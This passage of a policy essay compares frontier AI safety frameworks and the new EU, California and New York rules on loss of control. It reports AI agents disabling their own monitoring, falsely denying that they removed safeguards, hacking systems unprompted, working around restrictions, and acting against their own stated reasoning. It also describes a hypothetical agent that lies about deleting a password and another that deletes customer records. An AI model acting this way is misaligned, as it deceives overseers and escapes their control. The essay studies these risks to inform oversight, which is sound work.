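Some of Amazon's safeguards are in the model itself, such as training it to refuse. Others are in software that Amazon runs around the model, including input and output filters and usage monitoring. Anyone who downloads the weights can train away the safeguards in the model and doesn't have to install the others.

Amazon's reports show how much it relies on filters and monitoring. When Nemesys found that Nova 2.0 Lite gave people uplift in radiological attack planning, Amazon improved its filters and increased its monitoring. If Nova 2.0 Lite had been an open-weights model, anyone could have run a copy without either. Amazon can filter what customers do with Ergo on its own cloud service, but other companies that offer the model decide for themselves what to filter. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price comparison, listed nine providers offering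 Ergo two days after its release, one of them cheaper than Amazon.

Amazon also can't take back copies of Ergo. METR advised retesting Nova Premier periodically, since a model's abilities can change as developers adjust it. If better tools later made Ergo far more useful for hacking than Amazon's tests had suggested, Amazon could publish a warning and a safer version, but anyone could keep using the old one. With a closed model, it could tighten the filters the same day or switch the model off. A promise to add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold therefore offers much less protection when the company no longer controls the copies.

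Misalignment raises a similar problem even when nobody wants to cause harm. If the office manager's company runs Ergo on its own server and the agent deletes four hundred customer records, Amazon won't see it happen. Cohere can't see such faults in its private deployments either, but it at least has a contract with the customer, who might report them.

Amazon has a reasonable defence for releasing Ergo anyway. Its weapons and cyberattack thresholds count only uplift beyond what is already publicly available, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are also public, beats Ergo on most of the public benchmarks in Amazon's launch post. KIberblick also puts Kimi ahead on an independent index, with 47 points to Ergo's 38. A criminal looking for a capable model without filters therefore already had a better one. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others' models, so the baseline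 rises with each release and, by this reasoning, no single company ever adds much to the danger. The argument also doesn't cover a model's own mistakes.

### Training that survives retraining

The safeguard in the framework that comes closest to addressing the retraining problem is the one against malicious fine-tuning. It aims to train the model so that later training on harmful examples doesn't easily undo its refusals. When customers fine-tune a closed model through Amazon's own service, this is one of several protections, because Amazon can also inspect the training data and reject a suspicious job. With open weights it is the only protection, and people can try any method of undoing the refusals in private, as often as they like.

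Ergo's size offers a little protection, since the expensive hardware needed to retrain its 1.1 trillion parameters would stop a hobbyist, though not a well-funded group.

Neither Nova report contains evidence that the resistance works. METR judged that modest fine-tuning was unlikely to bring Nova Premier up to the AI research threshold, but that judgment concerns the model's abilities and has no bearing on whether its refusals would survive. As a simple test, Amazon could give a few engineers the weights, a fixed budget and a week to remove the refusals, then measure how many harmful requests the model answered before and after. If they succeeded for a few hundred dollars, Amazon shouldn't count the refusals as a safeguard for an open model.

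The safeguard is also aimed at malicious customers, but honest customers can make a model behave badly by accident. Amazon promotes open weights partly because customers can adapt the model with their own data. The office manager's company might train Ergo on several years of support records, in which busy employees often closed difficult cases by deleting them. The company would then have taught Ergo the behaviour it least wanted, even though nothing in the data looks harmful. Resistance to malicious fine-tuning probably wouldn't prevent this.

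Open weights make one of METR's recommendations easier to follow. METR wanted some of the Nova Premier trials repeated with the safeguards off, which only Amazon could arrange. Anyone with enough hardware can now run Ergo without safeguards, test it in simulations like Amazon's and publish how often it breaks the rules, though only after its release.

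## Laws naming loss of control and Microsoft's revision of February 2026

Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere wrote their frameworks in February 2025 to keep voluntary promises, and nobody could penalise them for leaving a risk out. That began to change within months, as the European Union, California and New York each adopted rules requiring certain developers to have a safety framework. All three sets of rules name loss of control as a danger. Microsoft added loss of control to the risks it tracks when it revised its framework in February 2026, but it did not define levels for rating a model on that risk.

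### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. They can show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, which means less paperwork and more predictability for them. Other companies have to prove compliance another way.

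One of the Code's three chapters covers safety and security, and it applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover only five to fifteen companies. In a statement reproduced with the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass that compute threshold within a few years.

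Signatories must assess every such model for four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes begins with misalignment with human intent or values and includes self-replication, deception, and AI systems that create or improve other AI systems on their own. This covers both the danger the three companies had left off their lists and the one Amazon had treated mainly as a route to weapons.

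The Code's most demanding rule concerns thresholds, which it calls tiers. For each risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may also consider what it tends to do. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model. If tiers don't suit a risk, a company may use another kind of criterion, but not for the four named risks. So a signatory with a model in scope must write measurable tiers for loss of control, describe the safeguards each tier would need, and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

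### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, is about "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
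- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Only the first of these requires a person to take part. The second would cover a model that emptied bank accounts by itself, even if nobody had asked it to.

California's definition leaves out information that the public could get from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model of the kind these companies train, so dangerous information still counts if the only other source is another company's AI. This weakens the argument Amazon could make for releasing Ergo with open weights, that a rival open model was already more capable.

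Two kinds of incident that developers must report also concern control. The first is a loss of control that kills or injures somebody. The second, which doesn't require an injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is nearly a copy of California's law. The governor signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, concludes that the two states now require identical frameworks. The wording differs slightly, though. California requires companies to describe how they "approach" each subject, while the text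 from the New York State Senate requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. New York also gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a company breaks its own framework.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
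|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | AI Act duties apply from 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute used in training | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue that triggers the duty to publish a framework | No revenue limit, though simpler rules for small firms | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year |
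| Review of the framework | At least every 12 months once a model is on the market | At least once a year | At least once a year |

The American laws require less of smaller companies. A company that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million must still publish a report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Only larger companies must publish and follow a framework. Their frameworks must cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that it evades oversight. In California, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months.

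Neither state sets a threshold or specifies how strict one should be. A company has to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, so it could arguably satisfy California by explaining that it is still working out how to define one for loss of control. That explanation is less likely to satisfy the European Code.

### Which of the three companies do the rules cover?

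The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Cohere and Microsoft as signatories. The Code's safety chapter applies only to signatories that have a model with systemic risk. Whether a company has one depends on how much compute it used to train its models. Whether the American laws apply also depends on revenue. Microsoft and Amazon each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while Cohere's revenue appears to be below $500 million.

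Compute is harder to establish from outside, but a rule of thumb helps. For every token (a word or part of a word) that a model reads in training, the computers do about six operations per active parameter. Two of these run the model forwards, and about four work out how to adjust it. So:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Microsoft's newest base model, MAI-Base-2, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Business Insider. It would cross the European threshold after training on about 21 trillion tokens and the American one after about 208 trillion. Amazon's Ergo, with 55 billion active parameters, would need about 30 trillion and 300 trillion. Large models are commonly trained on tens of trillions of tokens, but hundreds of trillions would be unusual.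 Both companies could therefore easily reach the European threshold, but it is doubtful that either would reach the American one through pre-training alone.

MAI-Base-2 could still exceed the American threshold of 10^26 operations for two reasons. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told staff in October 2026 that Microsoft had used a quarter of the compute OpenAI used for the model behind GPT-5.6. If he is right and OpenAI used more than 4 × 10^26 operations, Microsoft passed 10^26. Both states also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which come after pre-training and can use a lot of compute.

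The European rules very probably apply to Microsoft and quite possibly to Amazon. The American framework rules would apply to either company once it trained a large enough model. Those rules probably do not apply to Cohere, whatever models it trains, and the European safety chapter applies to it only if one of its models counts as having systemic risk. Microsoft and Amazon do not take on any of these duties merely by hosting another developer's model.

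### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft describes the new version in its change log as a one-year update "following finalization of" the EU Code, the RAISE Act and SB 53. New York's governor had not yet signed the amended RAISE Act, which would not take effect for almost another year, so Microsoft was partly acting in advance.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
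| Models it screens | Those that teams expect to have frontier abilities, and any with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training | Those within the scope of frontier rules such as the three above, and those that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change to a released model's risk profile |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
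| Publication of revisions | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days, if material |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Among the example mitigations | Absent |

The autonomy levels are word for word the same. So is the rule that a model needs a low or medium rating for release.

The two additions probably come from the European Code. The Code names exactly four risks, and Microsoft already tracked two of them and added the other two. The California and New York laws don't mention manipulation. Microsoft's definition of harmful manipulation, an ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale", is also close to the Code's, which refers to the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". Microsoft may also have come to take these risks more seriously, but the change log mentions only the laws.

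Some of the other changes make the framework stricter. The old compute trigger counted only pre-training, so it would have missed a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and another 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The new version covers that model because its total compute is above the American line. Microsoft now also screens models after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into a usable product and often make it more capable. It also screens another company's model if Microsoft has fine-tuned it with more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

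Other changes loosen the framework. In 2025, a team aiming for frontier abilities had to have its model screened, however little compute it used. The revision removed that requirement, so an unusually efficient model below the legal compute thresholds could avoid the procedure altogether, though Microsoft's general rules on responsible AI would still apply. Models used only internally may also escape it. The European duties centre on models that a company puts on the market, and the American ones start at 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that Microsoft used only in its own American offices might therefore fall outside both.

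Microsoft also deleted its definition of "frontier capabilities", the test for which screened models got the deeper assessment. Under the old definition, a model that only matched its strongest rival didn't qualify. Staff can now send such a model for deeper assessment, but they no longer have a written standard for deciding which models to send.

Fewer repeat assessments matter most for autonomy. Suppose Microsoft rates a model medium at release, and eight months later somebody builds better agent software that lets it do several days' work. Under the old rule, testers would have examined the model again within six months. Now they need to notice a material change first. Microsoft has a fair chance of noticing, because it still repeats the benchmark screening every six months, partly to catch better tools. But both of its examples of a material change involve fine-tuning, and here only the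 software around the model has changed.

### What Microsoft means by loss of control

Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to "undermine effective human control through adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms". When such a model is deployed, people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Microsoft doesn't explain the three adjectives, but the office manager's agent can illustrate them. After she cancels its login, an adaptive agent might find another way into the database. A deceptive one might tell her that it has stopped but carry on. A self-reinforcing one might use each permission to give itself another, which would make it harder to remove the longer it runs.

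Microsoft's definition is close to the European one but treats loss of control as an ability, as the rest of its framework does. The Code also allows companies to consider what a model tends to do. Microsoft does not use the word "misalignment".

Like Amazon's undefined "deploy", the phrase "when deployed" also leaves unclear whether the company's own use is covered. If an AI agent evaded its supervisors inside Microsoft's research division, that would be a loss of control by any ordinary standard. California law separately requires a large developer's framework to address that case.

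### Taking a model through the procedure

Appendix I of the framework has a table of risk levels, from low to critical, for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. For loss of control it has a paragraph instead, in which Microsoft writes that it is "studying and progressing methods" and researching how to test for this risk before release and how to set "appropriate risk acceptance criteria".

Suppose Microsoft has trained a new office agent with enough compute to come under the European rules. Microsoft therefore first screens the agent with benchmarks for the same six general abilities as before, none of which measures whether a model resists being stopped. The agent scores high enough to go on to the deeper assessment.

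Testers there ask it to convert the haulage company's invoices. It stalls when the file server's address changes, so it rates medium for autonomy. It refuses questions about weapons and rates low for both weapons and cyberattacks.

The testers then test for loss of control. In 200 trials, they interrupt the agent halfway through the job and tell it to stop and delete its copy of the server password. It does so in 194 trials. In the other six, it reports that it has deleted the password but keeps a copy, apparently so that it can finish the invoices later.

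The framework now requires a score of low, medium, high or critical for each tracked risk "on the basis of the framework's capability thresholds", but testers can't look up which score to give a result such as six deceptions in 200 trials (3%). One tester might score it low because the deceptions only served to finish the agent's work and a person could still change the password. Another might score it high because the agent lied about an instruction to stop.

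Each later step depends on the missing score. Microsoft applies extra mitigations to models rated high or critical, and this agent has no rating. Staff then retest the model to make sure its abilities rate low or medium, which they cannot establish. Finally, the executives should receive a written case that the model is at a "low or medium risk level", but there is no standard on which to base that case for this risk.

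Microsoft could deal with the gap in several ways:

- It could treat a risk without levels as one that can't block a release. The agent then goes on sale, and adding loss of control to the list has made no difference.
- It could read the rule literally. No model can get a low or medium rating on a scale that doesn't exist, so Microsoft could never release a model that reached this stage. It can hardly have meant that.
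- Its staff could judge the agent by internal criteria that Microsoft has not published. This is the most sensible option, and possibly what happens, but outsiders could not tell whether Microsoft had kept to its framework.

One general safeguard remains. Microsoft still promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", and a worried tester could invoke that promise against this agent. But "sufficiently" normally means reducing the risk to medium, and the framework defines no medium level here.

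### Could Microsoft have written the levels?

Microsoft can fairly answer that nobody has an agreed way to do this. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, observes in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that SB 53 and the EU Code use the term "loss of control" although policymakers lack an "actionable, shared understanding" of it. Microsoft openly admitted that the work is unfinished, and inventing a scale might have been worse.

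Microsoft could still have set a rough provisional level. Google DeepMind had published one a year earlier, based on whether it could rule out a model undermining human control. Microsoft could also have based a level on both what a model can do and how often it misbehaves. For example, a model might count as medium if it can hide a side task from an automated monitor but deceives the person in charge in fewer than one trial in a hundred.

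Testers could measure that. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no deception in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean trials would give roughly 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The office agent, with six deceptions in 200 trials, would clearly fail. The method's weakness is that it assumes the model behaves the same way in trials as at work, but the model may recognise a test. Signatories of the Code therefore have to use testing methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators.

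It is also doubtful that the published text would satisfy the Code, which requires measurable tiers for this risk. But the requirement applies only once a company has a model with systemic risk, and Microsoft may not have had one in February 2026. Signatories also give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks, so regulators may have seen levels that the public has not. The question is still pressing because Microsoft had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 by October. Microsoft's procedure calls for screening during and after pre-training, and a finished version of the model would need a loss-of-control rating if it reached the deeper assessment.

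Microsoft's list of mitigations no longer includes automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought. This fits poorly with the new entry, since that monitoring was the listed mitigation best suited to catching a model that plans to keep a password. Microsoft may well still do it, because the list only gives examples. The Code includes transparency into a model's reasoning among its own examples of safeguards.

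Microsoft also kept the sentence that leaves "longer-term or more speculative capabilities" to research. It now tracks loss of control as a risk that could emerge in the short to medium term, so officially the risk is no longer speculative, but the appendix offers only research to address it.

Harmful manipulation has no levels either, but Microsoft's terms of service at least prohibit customers from using its AI to manipulate people. Microsoft has no equivalent rule for loss of control, because the terms of service don't bind the model.

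### Published ratings and government testing

In the 2026 version, Microsoft again promises to publish each model's risk classification, but it is unclear whether the company has done so for its newest models. *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Microsoft AI's launch post for seven models, describes MAI-Thinking-1 as a medium-sized reasoning model that matches leading models on important software engineering benchmarks.

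An autonomy rating would give customers quite different information. A flagship model that codes about as well as the best AI models might be close to the high level, which covers models that code as well as human experts. But a medium-sized model may fall below the laws' compute thresholds, in which case the 2026 framework doesn't require Microsoft to rate it. The 2025 version probably would have required at least a screening, because the model was the company's leading reasoning model.

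Microsoft has restricted another model in a way that looks like one of the framework's mitigations. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* limits this security model to a private preview inside a single Microsoft product, with extra approval requirements, because its abilities are "dual-use", meaning useful for both attack and defence.

Microsoft also has agreements with two government testing bodies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) will evaluate frontier models before release and do "targeted research" on their abilities and security. CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI at the same time. Britain's AI Security Institute will work with Microsoft on ways to evaluate "high-risk AI capabilities" and the safeguards against them, according to its *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*. The institute and Microsoft will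 also study how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations.

Neither description mentions loss of control by name, but both could cover it. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the American work as tests that probe "unexpected behaviors, misuse pathways, and failure modes". Secretly keeping a password would be an unexpected behaviour for an agent. The British work concerns "high-risk capabilities", the phrase Microsoft uses in its framework for the five risks it tracks, so it could cover all of them. However, the only dangers Microsoft names in the announcement are cyberattacks and "other criminal misuses".

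Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) makes a more direct link to AI agents, acknowledging that they can increase the risk of "loss of effective control", and lists the revised framework among the company's responses. The research with CAISI that it describes is narrower, covering ways to detect techniques that compromise an agent's work. That would help when an outsider hijacks the office manager's agent, but not when the agent misbehaves on its own. The report also describes new controls that let customers require approval before an agent takes an irreversible action, and block or revoke an agent. These would have helped her more than anything in the framework, because the agent would have had to ask before deleting four hundred records.

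According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026*, the company was also working with the Australian and Singaporean institutes on evaluation methods by September 2026. If any of these partners produces a usable test for loss of control, Microsoft could base the missing levels on it.

### Amazon and Cohere

Amazon and Cohere's clearest public response to these laws was to sign the European Code. Neither appears to have changed its framework, and Amazon's staff were still using the company's three original thresholds half a year after the Code came out.

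If one of Amazon's models counts as having systemic risk, the Code requires tiers for loss of control and manipulation, and Amazon's public framework has neither. As with Microsoft, the AI Office may have a fuller version. California's law leaves less room for an unpublished version, because a large developer has to publish its framework on its website and can redact it only for reasons such as trade secrets and security. If Amazon trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, it will have to explain publicly how it manages the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company, which its 2025 framework doesn't discuss.

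The Code is an odder fit for Cohere. Its signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, "particularly" for risks where scientific data does "not yet permit a complete assessment". Cohere had treated immature data in its own framework as a reason to concentrate on other risks. Cohere can hold both positions as long as none of its models counts as having systemic risk. Once one does, it will have to write measurable tiers for loss of control, though as a smaller company it may be able to use a simplified procedure.

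## What the three companies said about controlling AI in 2026

When Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere wrote their frameworks, most of the evidence that AI agents act against their developers' intentions came from experiments. By autumn 2026, the largest developers were publishing cases from inside their own companies.

### Incidents that developers reported themselves

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In the best-known incident, which came to light in July, OpenAI's models were being tested for hacking ability when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, without being told to. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI announced this as the first known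 cyberattack that an AI had carried out by itself. The company called it a "warning shot" and blamed several patterns of misalignment, including reward hacking and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible.

In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", a remark that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and was delaying a larger training run until it had new safeguards.

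On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, both from that month. An agent working on a repair switched off the automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's internal chat, and it took this to cover the alerts too. Another agent, which was migrating a program, removed the program's connection to the monitoring system so that the result would match a reference version, then told the user it had not removed it. ABC News reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

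OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent keeps working past the point where it should have stopped. But it admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet, and began developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not rate the two cases among its most severe.

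On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies, while staff were testing it or using it internally. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

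Most of this is everyday misalignment. The agent that silenced the alerts made much the same mistake as the office manager's agent. The false denial is more worrying, because the user who asked about the monitor was trying to check the agent's work.

### Microsoft and "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman had set out his position the previous November in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He defines humanist superintelligence as extremely capable AI that always works in the service of people. Such systems would focus on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and stay within set limits. He doesn't want to build an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. He also distinguishes containing a system (keeping it secure and under control) from aligning it (making it care enough about people not to harm them). He knows of nobody with a reassuring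 answer to how to do either with a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers.

The essay fits the strict reading of Microsoft's framework fairly well. Under that reading, the company would have to weaken any model rated high for autonomy before releasing it. But the essay doesn't define a high degree of autonomy, so it doesn't settle whether Microsoft meant this.

The essay's other central idea, containment, belongs under loss of control, which Microsoft added to the framework three months later without defining levels for it. Some of Suleyman's limits would be easy to turn into levels. For instance, Microsoft could rule that an agent must never grant itself a permission, try to get it to do so in several hundred trials, and give it a high rating if any trial succeeds. This would also help clarify what "self-reinforcing" means in Microsoft's definition.

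Suleyman raised control again in a dispute with Anthropic, which in November 2026 began to enforce a ban on needless cruelty towards its models. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026) reports that he called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous". He argues that if developers tell models in training that their welfare matters, the models will become very hard to control.

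Whether or not he is right about welfare, the head of Microsoft's AI division is making an argument about what a model is inclined to do. On his account, if two models had identical abilities, the one that had learned to value its own welfare would be harder to shut down. The two would be hard to distinguish under Microsoft's framework, because it defines loss of control as an ability and both models would score the same on the six general abilities in its screening test. So he is worried about a cause of lost control that his company's own screening isn't designed to find.

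### Amazon on testing, slowing down and emergency brakes

The leading laboratories began arguing publicly in September about whether to slow down. A researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic said that people in the industry feared AI would "kill us all". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that development had to slow and that this would require companies to coordinate. He asked the US government to relax antitrust law so that they could work together on safety. Altman agreed with him about moderating the pace. L'Écho de Laval's *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026), a French version of a Canadian Press story, reports these positions.

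Amazon took a middle position, calling for testing but not a slowdown. In Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026), a spokesperson said developers should release models only when they were safe and fully tested, and warned of risks if the industry did not do this collectively. "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety," the spokesperson said.

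This is a fair summary of Amazon's framework, whose firmest promise also applies before public release. But a rule about release would have made little difference to the autumn's incidents, none of which involved customers. OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring during internal coding tasks, and Claude acted on real websites during evaluations and internal use. A developer could have kept every promise Amazon recommends while these things happened.

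Some of the harm also arose during testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of hacking ability, and Anthropic cut its evaluations off from the internet because of what Claude had done during them. A thorough test gives a capable agent tools, a hard goal and plenty of time, which are also the conditions in which it is most likely to do something unexpected. The better Amazon follows its own advice on testing, the more it needs rules for containing a model during tests, and its framework has little on that beyond general security.

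Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, went further in November, saying that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and that companies should be bold in putting AI to use (Moore, 2026, *'Get the foundation right'*).

This has some merit. The office manager stopped her agent by cancelling its login, but the records were already gone. A company that relies on stopping a model in time has to notice the problem first, and OpenAI's agents had interfered with the means of detecting problems.

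Even a well-built model needs a way to be stopped, and this is where Amazon's framework is weakest, because it doesn't promise to stop development. A week after Garman's remarks, Amazon released Ergo with open weights, so it can no longer stop others from using the model. An open model therefore has to be built well enough by the day of its release, and Amazon has not published evidence that Ergo was.

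### Gomez's case against rules written by a few laboratories

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, objected to Amodei's proposal much more strongly than Amazon did. On 13 September, Cohere published his essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, subtitled "AI Needs Evidenced Standards, Not A Cartel". Cohere had also used the word "evidenced" in February 2025 to describe the risks it would concentrate on.

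Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails and writes that this has never been in dispute. His objection is to who would write them. In his view, a few dominant companies in Silicon Valley are using fear to win an exemption from competition law, which would let them set safety standards for everybody and also decide how fast the technology advances. He offers two precedents:

- In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, designated three firms as official raters of bonds and never published criteria for how another firm could qualify. The companies whose bonds they graded paid them. According to Gomez, there were still only three such firms 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.
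- In 1985, European car makers obtained a broad exemption from competition law. They had argued that cars were so complex and so critical to safety that manufacturers needed control over who could sell and service them.

The car example is the closer match because the industry cited safety as its reason for wanting control of its own market. The rating agencies are a less helpful precedent for Gomez. Their worst failure was to call risky securities safe, so a regulator could conclude that AI needs stricter evaluators as well as more of them. The example also concerns who does the testing rather than what they should test for. Twenty competing evaluators would still have to decide whether to check a model for misalignment.

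Gomez repeated the argument in Toronto two days later. He said the risks of the technology are real but, as The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) put it, a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe. He thought people should be wary whenever a chief executive asks for an exemption from laws against cartels.

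Scott Alexander, a writer who has long taken the risks of advanced AI seriously, replied to this kind of argument a month later, though his opening case doesn't name Gomez. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points out that the leaders of the large laboratories were giving the same warnings before they had companies to protect. Alexander adds that independent experts are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

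This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, and it weakens Gomez's claim that fear is a pretext. It weakens his other claim much less, because sincere people can still write rules that happen to suit their own companies. A competition regulator would be right to ask about that even if Amodei's warning were entirely true.

### The risks Gomez accepts

In 2023, Gomez called debates about human extinction an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space" (Mollman, 2023). Kervin (2026) reports that he was still challenging doomsday predictions at the ALL IN conference in September 2026.

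The essay is more specific about the dangers he does accept. Cohere's systems run inside banks, telephone networks and defence ministries, and he writes that a failure there could disrupt financial systems, critical infrastructure or national security. He also warns that cyberattacks are becoming cheaper faster than defences are improving. French Tech Journal had reported in June that he named child safety and cyber threats as the obvious subjects for governments to coordinate on.

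His point about cyberattacks goes beyond Cohere's framework because it concerns a dangerous ability, and the framework sets no thresholds for those. He writes that a model able to find the weak points in a customer's code can find them in anybody's, and he describes a widening gap. Knowing how fast the gap is widening requires measuring how good each new model is at attacking, which Cohere's framework doesn't promise to do.

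His worry about failures in critical sectors could also cover misalignment. If an agent at a bank deletes the wrong accounts, that is the kind of failure he describes, and the bank's customers would care little whether a criminal, a software bug or the agent's own reading of its instructions caused it.

The people Gomez accuses of exploiting fear seem to expect something similar, so the two sides are closer on this risk than the word "cartel" suggests. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for the public reaction to a large AI-related disaster. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water.

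Gomez presents a choice between rules based on scientific evidence and rules dictated by a few executives. But most of the evidence on misalignment comes from those executives' companies. The public knows about OpenAI's 19 cases because OpenAI published them. The large laboratories run the most capable agents and hold the records of what those agents did, so a regulator who wanted evidence-based standards would first need those records. Compulsory reporting would therefore serve Gomez's purpose better than leaving disclosure to the companies he distrusts.

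### What Cohere saw in a rival's model

On 26 October, Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, about one of the Qwen3.8 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cohere was running the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing. The model had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools when it tried to send a diagnostic file to remote storage in Beijing.

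Cohere presents this as a lesson in data security. Its case suggests that an open model run on a company's own servers could still send data outside the company if it has tools and internet access, though many companies believe this can't happen. Many companies are exposed, since Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year before March 2026.

The post also describes misalignment, at least in the sense that the model took an action its user had not intended. Someone might have trained the model to send such files, or it might have learned to do so in an environment where uploading diagnostics was normal. Or its written reasoning may be an unreliable guide to what it does next. Some of these explanations should worry a customer much more than others, and one attempt in one sandbox isn't enough to tell which is right.

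Whatever the cause, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning would have found nothing wrong, because the reasoning indicated that no tool use would follow. This is a problem for any safeguard that depends on a model's chain of thought. A monitor that also checked the model's actions would have caught the attempt, and a server with no internet access would have blocked it. Cohere's framework already recommends isolating environments from one another.

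Cohere's warning about one open model does not mean it opposes open weights in general. Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, reports that in July Cohere signed a letter supporting them from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. It is more striking that Cohere checked whether a model did what it said it would do and published the mismatch as a risk, but does not commit in its framework to running the same check on its own models.

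### Do the incidents pass Cohere's own test?

In February 2025, Cohere wrote that it would judge models by risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". A risk has to meet only one of these three conditions, so the test is easy to pass.

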